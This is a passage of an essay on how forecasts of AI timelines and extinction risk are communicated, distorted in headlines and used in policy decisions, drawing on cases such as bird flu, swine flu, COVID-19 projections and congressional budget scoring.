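Some writers reduced the survey's timeline answers in the same way. Campanella (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, reported a 50% probability that AI could beat humans at any cognitive task by 2047. He kept the probability, but readers could not tell from it that a nearly equivalent question had given a date 69 years later.

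In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

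Many outlets reported the number correctly. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which relayed a BBC report, both kept "more than" in their headlines. The BBC also mentioned the low risk from existing models. Gulf Daily News, in wording that matches the BBC's, added that Hubinger had not explained how AI might wipe people out.

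The errors crept in elsewhere, and most of them were small:

- **The floor became an estimate.** Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, quoted Hubinger's post in full but put plain "10%" in the headline. Hubinger had given a lower bound, and 10% is the lowest figure it allows.
- **A condition appeared.** Maxwell also wrote that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards". Hubinger had attached no such condition. His figure was for what he expected to happen, including whatever safeguards people manage to build.
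- **The period shrank.** The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) had "within the next decade" in the text and "within the decade" in the subheading, which a reader could take to mean by 2030.
- **The number changed owner.** Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, joined Hubinger's probability to Coxon's deadline and gave the result to Coxon. The body of the article attributes the figure correctly.

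Chen's version, on a minor website, is the most serious distortion. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would amount to about 4% by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would amount to about 22% over ten years. The headline therefore more than doubles the risk implied by Hubinger's lower bound, using a number he gave. He was worried about future systems, not present ones, so he presumably thought the early years safer than the later ones, which would make the exaggeration larger.

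Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) erred in the other direction, opening with researchers who had acknowledged a "non-zero" chance of extinction. It was more careful further down, warning that there is no scientific way to determine the odds and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. It also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose figure is 10–20%, calling such estimates "a wild guess". Yet it listed his figure with Elon Musk's 20%, the 10–25% of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the 99.99% of the researcher Roman Yampolskiy without noting which kind of doom each person meant, so readers would take them as estimates of the same outcome.

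Other critics objected to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most people without a technical background, including journalists, hear "10%" from an alignment science lead and take it for an expert estimate. No field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI, and Gold objects that these figures come from prior belief and judgement, not data or a model. The coverage partly supports him. The BBC presented the figure as Hubinger's belief, but the same sentence introduced him as a top safety researcher, which gives the belief an authority that the post did not claim. Gold's remedy is to warn people without numbers, but that would leave headline writers with only "could kill all humans", which fits a risk of one in a million as well as one in ten.

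Axios reported that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. According to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the UN on AI, suggested that some of the messages might be publicity from companies approaching stock market listings. Giving an interval would not have answered that suspicion, which was about motives rather than precision.

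### Five to 150 million deaths

Unlike any of these forecasters, a UN official gave reporters only a wide range in 2005. David Nabarro, a doctor whom the UN had just appointed to coordinate its response to bird flu, told a press conference in New York on 29 September that the next influenza pandemic could kill from 5 million to 150 million people.

BBC News ran the story under the headline "Bird flu 'could kill 150m people'". The reporter had understood Nabarro, since the opening sentence gave both ends of his range. But the headline had room for one number, and Nabarro had given no best estimate. It used 150 million because that was the more newsworthy end, though "Bird flu could kill 5 million" would have been just as faithful to what he said.

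The World Health Organization distanced itself from the figures within a day. Its influenza spokesman, Dick Thompson, told reporters in Geneva that the agency's official estimate was 2 million to 7.4 million deaths. The two ranges overlap only between 5 million and 7.4 million, so to newspaper readers the UN and its own health agency seemed to flatly disagree.

The ranges rested on different assumptions about the virus. In October the WHO explained that it had based its estimate on the comparatively mild pandemic of 1957, and had chosen a conservative figure because it gave countries a useful and plausible target for planning. It acknowledged that estimates based on a virus closer to that of 1918, which killed tens of millions, were much higher. Nabarro's range covered both kinds of pandemic, so the WHO's correction left out severe outcomes that his remark had included.

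The top of Nabarro's range was 30 times the bottom, and the same rough measure of width gives 33 for Ord's interval for transformative AI. Ord also gives a median and a probability, which Nabarro did not, so a reporter who wants a single figure from Ord can at least use the median.

The next influenza pandemic came in 2009. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, fewer than the low end of either range.

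## What policymakers do with a wide forecast

The World Health Organization defended its low estimate of flu deaths as a target that countries could plan around. Governments also usually ask for a single number so that they can plan. A health ministry has to order a definite quantity of drugs, and a finance ministry can't enter a range in a budget that has to add up.

### One number for the budget

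The economist Charles Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on weak evidence. His main example in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018) is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for the US Congress how a bill would affect the deficit. On the usual reading, the 1974 act that created the office requires a single figure for each bill. In 2010 the CBO and a congressional tax committee estimated that Barack Obama's health reform would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In 2017 they estimated that a bill to repeal part of that reform would save $337 billion. The CBO warned that the 2017 estimate was uncertain and said it had aimed for the middle of the distribution of possible outcomes, but it did not publish the distribution. The economist Alan Auerbach wrote of similar estimates for tax changes that an honest analyst could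 often have reported a number twice or half as large. Both parties use the CBO's estimates anyway, and reporters mostly accept them without question.

People who produce such figures have given Manski their reasons. When he presented early work on ranges at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that a range was no use: "The client needs a point." In 2010, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, told him that Congress would be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its scores. Manski also repeats a story, which he considers perhaps apocryphal, in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a likely range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

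Manski examines three defences of giving a single figure instead of a range and finds all of them weak or limited. The first is that the public can't cope with uncertainty. He thinks there is little evidence for this, and the experiments on ranges and trust mostly support him. The second is that a single assumption makes a decision easier, which is true, but the decision will be worse if the assumption is wrong. The third is that an agreed figure helps people coordinate. This seems the best of the three, because departments that each argued from their own forecast might never settle a budget. An agreed figure also protects the official who uses it, because she can tell an auditor that she followed the official estimate. If she chose a figure from within a range, she would have to defend the choice herself.

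Manski proposes that the CBO publish a low and a high score, for example the 10th and 90th percentiles, and keep a single figure between them if the law requires one. The Bank of England already publishes its growth forecasts as a fan chart, which shows a widening band of possible outcomes.

No official body forecasts AI timelines the way the Congressional Budget Office forecasts the US budget, so a minister who asks for one date gets several, such as 2028 from one expert and 2045 from another. Manski calls contradictory predictions, each stated with confidence, "dueling certitudes". They leave the minister with no agreed date and no account of how unsure each expert is.

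### The odds on bin Laden

Intelligence agencies tend to avoid numbers. Ken Pollack, a former CIA analyst, explains in KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) that a figure such as 67% sounds as if the analysts really know what will happen. He was therefore surprised to learn how many percentages Obama had heard before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

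In spring 2011 the CIA suspected that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) uses published accounts to describe a meeting that March at which Obama's advisers estimated the probability that bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA team put it as high as 95%, and the agency's deputy director of intelligence said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, but some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and he reportedly concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

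Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities is equivalent to its average when a decision has to be made now. A president who hears "between 40% and 80%" and has no reason to favour either end should therefore act as he would on 60%. If he acts on less, he is treating the low figure as likelier without any evidence for that. The plain average of the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser would then discount the lowest estimate, because it came from a "red team" told to be sceptical, and perhaps the highest, because the person who gave it was running the hunt.

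Averaging advisers' probabilities works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air exercises and moves to 40%. Someone who knew both facts would probably put the chance above 40%, but the average is only 35%. AI forecasters also rely on different evidence, some on benchmark trends and others on economic history, so the average of their probabilities may differ from what someone who knew all of it would conclude.

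John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that Obama settled on fifty-fifty and stresses that Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. On that account, he needed to judge whether the raid was worth ordering even though the house might be the wrong one, and a better average would have helped him less than Friedman and Zeckhauser suppose. According to KUNC, Obama publicly spoke of a "55-45 situation".

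Averaging forecasts makes sense for yes-or-no questions but not for dates. If one forecaster says 2027 and another says 2050, the average is mid-2038, and a plan designed for 2038 could be wrong whichever forecaster is right. Friedman and Zeckhauser similarly want analysts to describe many possible outcomes and attach a single probability to each. An official can therefore reasonably ask for one number if her question is "how likely is this before the next election?" but not if it is "when will this happen?" On Kokotajlo's March 2026 curve, the answer to the first question is 28% for the present presidential term.

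### How officials act on exact probabilities

Pollack's worry that exact figures mislead policymakers is common in his profession. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested the worry in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers at about the rank of colonel.

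In the first experiment, officials read about a proposed operation, with the odds given in either words or percentages. One group of 199 read about a plan to rescue three American hostages in Syria. Half read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected compound and that, if so, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The other half read 65% and 80% instead. Support for the raid averaged 5.33 on a seven-point scale among those who read words and 4.52 among those who read numbers. Willingness to wait for more information averaged 3.14 among those who read words and 4.11 among those who read numbers.

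If exact figures gave officials false confidence, the numbers should have had the opposite effect. One possible explanation is that readers could multiply the percentages. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of saving them if they are give a 52% chance of success, which readers could not calculate from "likely" and "very likely". Friedman and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave open whether the officials were weighing the risk more carefully or were reluctant to act on numerical judgements.

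The evidence from the other 208 officials was weaker. They read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces, with odds that ranged from poor to good. Giving the odds as numbers lowered their support by only 0.10 points overall, which was not statistically significant. Among 1,458 members of the public who read the same stories, support fell by 0.45 points, which was clearly significant. Numbers did not consistently raise support for a risky operation in any group.

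Officials did do worse with numbers when they had to produce the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, the 208 officials judged the chances that 35 statements about foreign affairs were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages scored 14% worse on accuracy than those who chose from seven phrases, because their answers were closer to 0% or 100%. Their answers were on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. The more accurate half of the officials did about equally well either way.

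Officials are often too sure of their judgements. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on 63,130 probability judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries. Statements that they rated 90% likely were true 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain throughout. The bias appeared whether they answered in words or in numbers. Two minutes of training reduced it significantly, so it may be fairly easy to correct. However, these were quick survey answers, and earlier studies of real intelligence forecasts gave mixed results. One, of 1,514 Canadian forecasts, found the analysts too cautious.

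None of these experiments compared a range with a single figure, so they can't show how a minister would react to "2027 to 2050". They are closer to the choice between describing the risk of extinction as "meaningful" and as 10%. They suggest that the percentage would make officials less willing to gamble and more interested in further evidence. In a hostage rescue, the raid is the gamble and waiting is the cautious course, but with AI, officials disagree about which course is the gamble, because a government that waits for evidence also lets development continue.

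### Picking a date and waiting for certainty

In his essay for Forethought, Ord predicts that when an expert explains how uncertain AI timelines are, many ministers will believe whichever date in the credible range suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not erupt, since the experts consider that outcome credible too. Ord also expects ministers to wait for the uncertainty to clear. He warns against this because he thinks the uncertainty will last until transformative AI is nearly here, when only crude, hurried measures will be available.

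There is little evidence for either expectation. Friedman's results make the first more plausible, since an official who privately favours 2045 will probably hold that view too firmly. The closest example Ord gives is the American export controls on advanced chips. He writes that White House staff knew the controls might push China to build its own chip industry, but were focused on shorter timelines. A focus on early dates therefore shaped the policy, but the staff may have sincerely believed in those dates rather than chosen them for convenience.

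The best evidence on whether a wide forecast leads policymakers to wait is indirect. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. Fifty-seven percent thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys. ChatGPT came out during that time, so the rise fits the idea that officials respond more to visible events than to forecasts. But the survey didn't give officials a forecast, and a township official may be right to expect few decisions about AI. People who brief legislators on AI could provide better evidence, but few of them seem to have described publicly how legislators react to a wide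 forecast.

Waiting for more information is sometimes the right choice. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts should give each estimate with its "responsiveness", meaning how far it might move in the time available. They write three imaginary briefings that all put the chance of bin Laden being in the compound at 70%. In the first, the agencies have exhausted every source, and in a month the estimate will still be between 60% and 80%. In the second, new information will probably raise it to 80% but may lower it to 50% or rule the compound out. In the third, there is an even chance that spying already under way will settle the question within the month. A president gains least by waiting in the first case and most in the third.

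AI timelines fall between those extremes. Leading forecasters moved their dates by months or years during 2026, so a minister who waits a year will learn something. But the new forecasts still cover a wide span of years, so she will probably face much the same problem with a different median. She can also use a forecast to estimate the risk of waiting. Kokotajlo's March curve gave about a 10% chance that AI would match top experts within a year, so a one-year delay carried about a 10% risk of being too late for any measure that had to be in place first.

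### Whether governments should use extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think officials should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction.

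A forecaster can point to similar past events, as a car insurer does with accident records, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. She can reason from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate how often large asteroids hit from how often small ones do, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Or she can offer her own judgement and ask people to trust her record.

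Narayanan and Kapoor show that no feasible track record could justify that trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%, so she badly overstates one-in-a-million risks. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that she was the worse forecaster. A forecaster who exaggerates rare disasters could have an excellent record on everything else.

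The estimates vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI experts and superforecasters together for months and rewarded them for persuading one another. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the people who answer such questions are not a neutral sample, since belief in AI's power is one reason people become AI researchers.

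They also make an argument about legitimacy that would hold even if one of the estimates happened to be right. They say a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that it can't explain a guess to the people whose freedom it restricts. Their example is a limit on the open release of AI models.

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid assuming a probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that analysts who refuse to state a figure still imply one, and the same is true of decisions. Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost the United States $20 billion and remove a tenth of whatever risk there is that AI kills everyone. If we count only the 340 million Americans and value each life at $10 million, a little less than US agencies do, the rule is worth adopting if the risk is above about 1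 in 17,000. An official who rejects it because of the cost is acting as if the risk is lower than that, even if she has never named a figure. The superforecasters' median estimate is about 65 times that threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a reasonable answer. The same arithmetic at the superforecasters' 0.38% would justify a rule costing $1.3 trillion, and they warn that multiplying a guess by a near-infinite loss can justify almost anything. The claim that the rule removes a tenth of the risk is also a guess, and they believe that restrictions on AI development would probably raise the risk. But that belief is also a forecast about extinction. Aryeh Englander argued in a reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

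Pointing out the implicit number doesn't rebut Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy, which is the stronger part of their case, but it does show that the government has to justify inaction too. They want policies that fit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asks that the policies also help if the risk is high. A policy that meets both conditions doesn't need a probability estimate, but a policy against a large and unlikely disaster often won't help if the risk is negligible.

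Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies much less to timelines. They accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but they insist on clear definitions. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure. But the question defined parity by graduate exams in three subjects, so they thought the forecast gave policymakers very little information.

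### Scenarios and triggers

International bodies mostly describe several futures without saying how likely each one is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the work of more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The law firm Wiggin quotes its finding that progress up to 2030 could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's page *International AI safety report 2026*.

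The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes four classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the OECD considers all of them plausible. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, AI in the fastest class matches or surpasses people at remote work and pursues broad goals on its own. The OECD's work fed into the safety report, so the similarity between the two sets of scenarios is not independent confirmation. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science similarly set out five scenarios for 2030, including one called "AI Disappoints".

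Scenarios let experts who disagree sign the same document, and a planner can test a policy against each one. But a set of scenarios without probabilities is only a range. A minister who doesn't want to deal with AI can choose the scenario in which progress stalls and cite the OECD as evidence that it is plausible, which is the mistake Ord expects. The set also can't show her when a scenario looks less likely than before, as stalling should have after most groups of forecasters underestimated AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026.

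Another way to avoid naming a date is to tie a rule to a measurement. A developer or government can decide in advance that certain safeguards become compulsory once a model passes or fails a particular test. In 2025 several major developers released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Nobody had to forecast when the tests would give that result. Trowers & Hamlins reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks that year.

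These were the companies' own rules. The nearest thing in law is probably the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold is only an indirect measure of capability.

A trigger still depends on a forecast, though over a shorter period. If a safeguard takes a year to build, the test must give at least a year's warning, so whoever sets the threshold has to estimate how quickly models will go from crossing it to being dangerous. The International AI Safety Report calls the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". Evidence about risks arrives more slowly than new capabilities, so policymakers who act early may lock in the wrong measures, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

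### Two decisions

How much a wide forecast hinders a minister depends on the decision she has to make. Suppose a public office that tests new AI models costs $100 million a year and needs two years to become useful. It then prevents $150 million a year of ordinary harm, such as cyberattacks, and a one-time $10 billion of damage if transformative AI arrives while it is running. These amounts are invented. The arrival dates are the median and both ends of Ord's forecast interval, plus one earlier date.

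| Transformative AI arrives after | Cost of the office | Ordinary harm prevented | Damage prevented on arrival | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.1bn | 0 | 0 | −$0.1bn |
| 3 years | $0.3bn | $0.15bn | $10bn | +$9.85bn |
| 12 years | $1.2bn | $1.5bn | $10bn | +$10.3bn |
| 100 years | $10bn | $14.7bn | $10bn | +$14.7bn |

The office is worth its cost at every date in the interval, and the most it can lose is $200 million, if AI arrives just as the office becomes useful. A minister who asked for a single date before approving it would delay the decision for a fact that could not change it. The result depends heavily on the office's ordinary benefits. Without them, the office would only break even at the far end of the interval, so officials should debate those benefits rather than AI timelines.

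Export controls on chips are different, because the same policy may help if AI comes early and backfire if it comes late. Ord suggests that by 2035 the controls may have helped China, by giving it a reason to build a chip industry and 13 years to get good at making chips. In another invented example, the controls lengthen America's lead by ten months if the crucial AI arrives by January 2029, and by four months if it arrives in the next presidential term. They shorten the lead by four months if it arrives in the term after that, and by ten months if it arrives later. Ord's probabilities are approximate readings of his published figures, and his threshold is higher than Kokotajlo's.

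| Arrival | Effect on the lead | Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Ord, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2029 | +10 months | 28% | 10% |
| 2029–2033 | +4 months | 35% | 20% |
| 2033–2037 | −4 months | 13% | 15% |
| Later | −10 months | 24% | 55% |
| **Expected effect** | | **+1.3 months** | **−4.3 months** |

The two forecasts support opposite decisions, so in this case the minister needs to know how likely the early dates are. A single date would still mislead her. If she had only Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2028, she would expect the controls to gain ten months, but his full distribution supports a gain of little more than one. If she had only Ord's median, 2038, she would expect to lose ten months instead of about four.

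A policymaker could ask for chip export controls that expire in 2033 unless Congress renews them. That would reduce the loss if AI comes late but not eliminate it, because Chinese chip firms that had grown thanks to the controls would remain after the controls expired.

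## When a forecast date passes or is revised

When a forecast's date arrives, listeners can judge its accuracy as well as its precision. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) asked the same people to judge forecasts before and after the outcome, a few minutes apart.

Researchers told 250 Americans that a volcano was likely to erupt and that two geologists had predicted how far the lava would flow. One geologist gave a range of 25 to 35 km and the other 5 to 55 km. Both thought 30 km most likely, but only half of the participants saw that figure, and seeing it made no difference. Before learning the outcome, 88% of participants thought the geologist with the narrow range conveyed more certainty, and 87% thought he used more advanced models. Participants then read how far the lava had actually flowed and rated each forecast from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct).

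| Lava reached | Rating of the 25–35 km forecast | Rating of the 5–55 km forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 45 km | 3.24 | 5.31 |
| 55 km | 2.37 | 5.47 |
| 65 km | 2.31 | 4.11 |

The geologists had the same best guess and so made the same error, but participants thought the wide forecast was much more correct. Participants also gave it as much credit when the lava stopped at the edge of its range as when it stopped 10 km inside.

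In another experiment, people rated a narrow forecast lower than a wide one after the narrow one missed, even though both stated probabilities. The 248 participants read about a coming flood. One geologist gave a 50% chance that the water would extend 4–7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance that it would extend 2–9 km. One person could sincerely make both forecasts. When the water reached 8 km, beyond the narrow range, participants rated the narrow forecast 3.85 and the wide one 5.92. When it reached 9 km, the ratings were 2.79 and 6.21. A forecaster who gives a 50% interval expects the truth to fall outside it half the time, but participants still seem to have marked the narrow forecast down for missing.

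Under the boundary effect, ratings drop sharply at the edge of the interval and then fall further in proportion to the distance, so the first kilometre outside lowers the forecaster's rating more than the next one does.

This result seems to contradict the answers to the United Nations question, where 90% of people preferred a narrow range that missed the true value to a wide one that contained it, but the two studies differed. Yaniv and Foster's participants chose the better estimate, while participants here rated how correct each forecast was, and the wide ranges in this study were at most five times as wide as the narrow ones. If an AI milestone arrives in 2031, many people might say that "2027–2050" was more correct than "2027–2029" and still find it less informative.

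A forecaster can avoid the boundary effect by choosing a vaguer verb. When Teigen and colleagues described the top of a range as a value that "can" occur, participants judged outcomes above and below it to be consistent with the forecast. "AGI could arrive by 2027" would likewise still seem correct in 2028 if AGI had not arrived, because it rules out almost nothing.

### When the projection changes first

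Forecasters often revise a forecast before anyone can check it. In five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic, Kreps and Kriner studied how such revisions affect trust. Giving projected deaths as a range lowered trust in scientists, whereas playing down the uncertainty could raise support in the short term. But a later reversal in the projections could shrink that gain and might even lower trust in science.

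Criticism of the scientists by leading Democrats damaged trust more than criticism by Republicans, perhaps because people expected Democrats to defend the scientists. If so, an AI forecaster would lose more trust if a fellow researcher said she had overclaimed than if a company that had always disputed her said so.

COVID-19 projections changed within weeks, while much of the public was following them. AI forecasts change over months or years, and many people who hear a forecast never hear that it was revised. That may soften the effect of a reversal, but it also leaves those people remembering the original date.

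### Swine flu, climate and COVID-19

In July 2009 England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, told the health service to plan for a worst case in which 30% of the population caught swine flu and 65,000 people died. He also described a mild outbreak that would kill 3,100. Newspapers led with the 65,000 figure. In September, as doctors learned that the virus was mild, officials cut the worst case to 19,000 deaths, and in October they cut it to 1,000. By March 2010 swine flu had killed 457 people in the UK, about a seventh of the figure for the mild outbreak.

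Each time British officials lowered their estimate of swine flu deaths, the revision was sound practice and good news, but it made the first number look more foolish. In June 2010 the British MP Paul Flynn reported to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe that the health department had originally expected about 65,000 deaths. Officials had presented that figure as something to prepare for, but people could forget this qualification more easily than the number.

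The "12 years" climate deadline came from a report published in October 2018 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The panel wrote that keeping warming to about 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. The Guardian wrote in its headline that the world had 12 years "to limit climate change catastrophe". The following January, the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt that the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change, and later explained that she had not meant it literally. Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, publicly asked campaigners to stop suggesting that something globally bad would happen in 2030.

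That deadline has not passed, but the cut is not happening, since fossil-fuel emissions reached a record in 2024. The panel will have been right that the world needed deep cuts to stay near 1.5°C, but when 2030 comes, people who expected a catastrophe that year will think it was wrong. People easily misread a deadline for action as a predicted date of disaster. They could misread a warning that governments have until 2027 to prepare for AI in the same way.

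On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to stop it, a scenario they called unlikely. With partial measures, they expected roughly half as many deaths. The UK went into lockdown a week later, and on 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. Critics accused him of abandoning his forecast. He replied that he had not substantially changed his estimate of how many people the virus could kill, and that the lower figure assumed a lockdown.

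Nobody can check the 510,000 figure, because its condition never held. The 20,000 figure was much closer to an ordinary prediction, and it was far too low. Hospital deaths alone passed it within a month, and by mid-2022 more than 200,000 UK death certificates had listed COVID-19. Yet critics of Ferguson still mostly cite the 510,000.

### Judging AI forecasts before their dates

Critics declared early AI timelines wrong before the forecast dates had passed. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it a smaller advance than they had expected. Two days later David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and that events had now effectively disproved it.

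At that point 2027 was more than a year away, and Kokotajlo's median had been 2028. Sacks pointed out that the leading companies' models performed about equally well, whereas in the forecasts he was attacking, one company pulled far ahead. But this was evidence about who would lead, and only indirectly about the date.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave a more measured reading the same month. It looked at the time horizon tracked by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt had seen reasons to expect a much bigger jump, to tasks of eight hours, but this had not happened. Progress was a little faster than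 before but slower than in the boldest forecasts. Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of this assessment and gave a median of about the end of 2029. The evidence of August 2025 justified moving a forecast date by a year or two, but fell far short of disproving the forecast.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worded the forecast differently earlier that year, according to quotations that Ord collects for Forethought. In January he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely" in 2026–2027. In February he wrote that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would come "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The March statement left out the 2030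 limit, so critics will be able to call the forecast wrong in a few months if such systems haven't arrived.

Anthropic's supporters and critics may still disagree about whether its forecast came true. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in September 2026. Supporters can cite that, while critics can ask whether AI has done as well in other disciplines. Ord compares a term like AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can tell when they are below or above the cloud, but they may not agree on when they entered it. He notes that an article in Nature argued in February 2026 that existing systems should count as AGI, though he would set the bar higher.

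AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists twelve of the "loudest" public predictions about AI, five of them settled by mid-August. Of those five, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was correct. The other four gave dates that were too early: radiologists becoming obsolete, AI writing 90% of code, AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and AI agents joining the workforce that year.

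A list of the loudest predictions will include many that were too bold. Scoring forecasts as "hit" or "missed" also builds in the boundary effect, because a forecast that comes true three months late counts the same as one that is wrong by decades. Todd judged the company leaders by how far off they were, and was kinder to them. He thinks anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

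Ord writes that most people treat a named year as the moment they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope they hear it as a median. He expects some of these complaints when 2027 comes, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* and so many outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. The public may write off the wider community along with the forecaster, including people who never named the year. Ord therefore advises people who work on AI risk to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI comes late.

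### Eight years of moving dates

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published an unusually complete record of how its forecasts had changed. It listed the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland had held over the years, with quotations where it could find them.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
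| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The earliest figures are rough. The group inferred Kokotajlo's 2070 figure from his 2018 Metaculus forecast, which gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The 2030 figure from November 2020 was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

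Kokotajlo made his largest revision in 2020, when he moved his median date earlier by about twenty years. Over the next five years it moved only between 2027 and 2030. In January 2026, press reports wrongly described the last part of that movement as a dramatic retreat.

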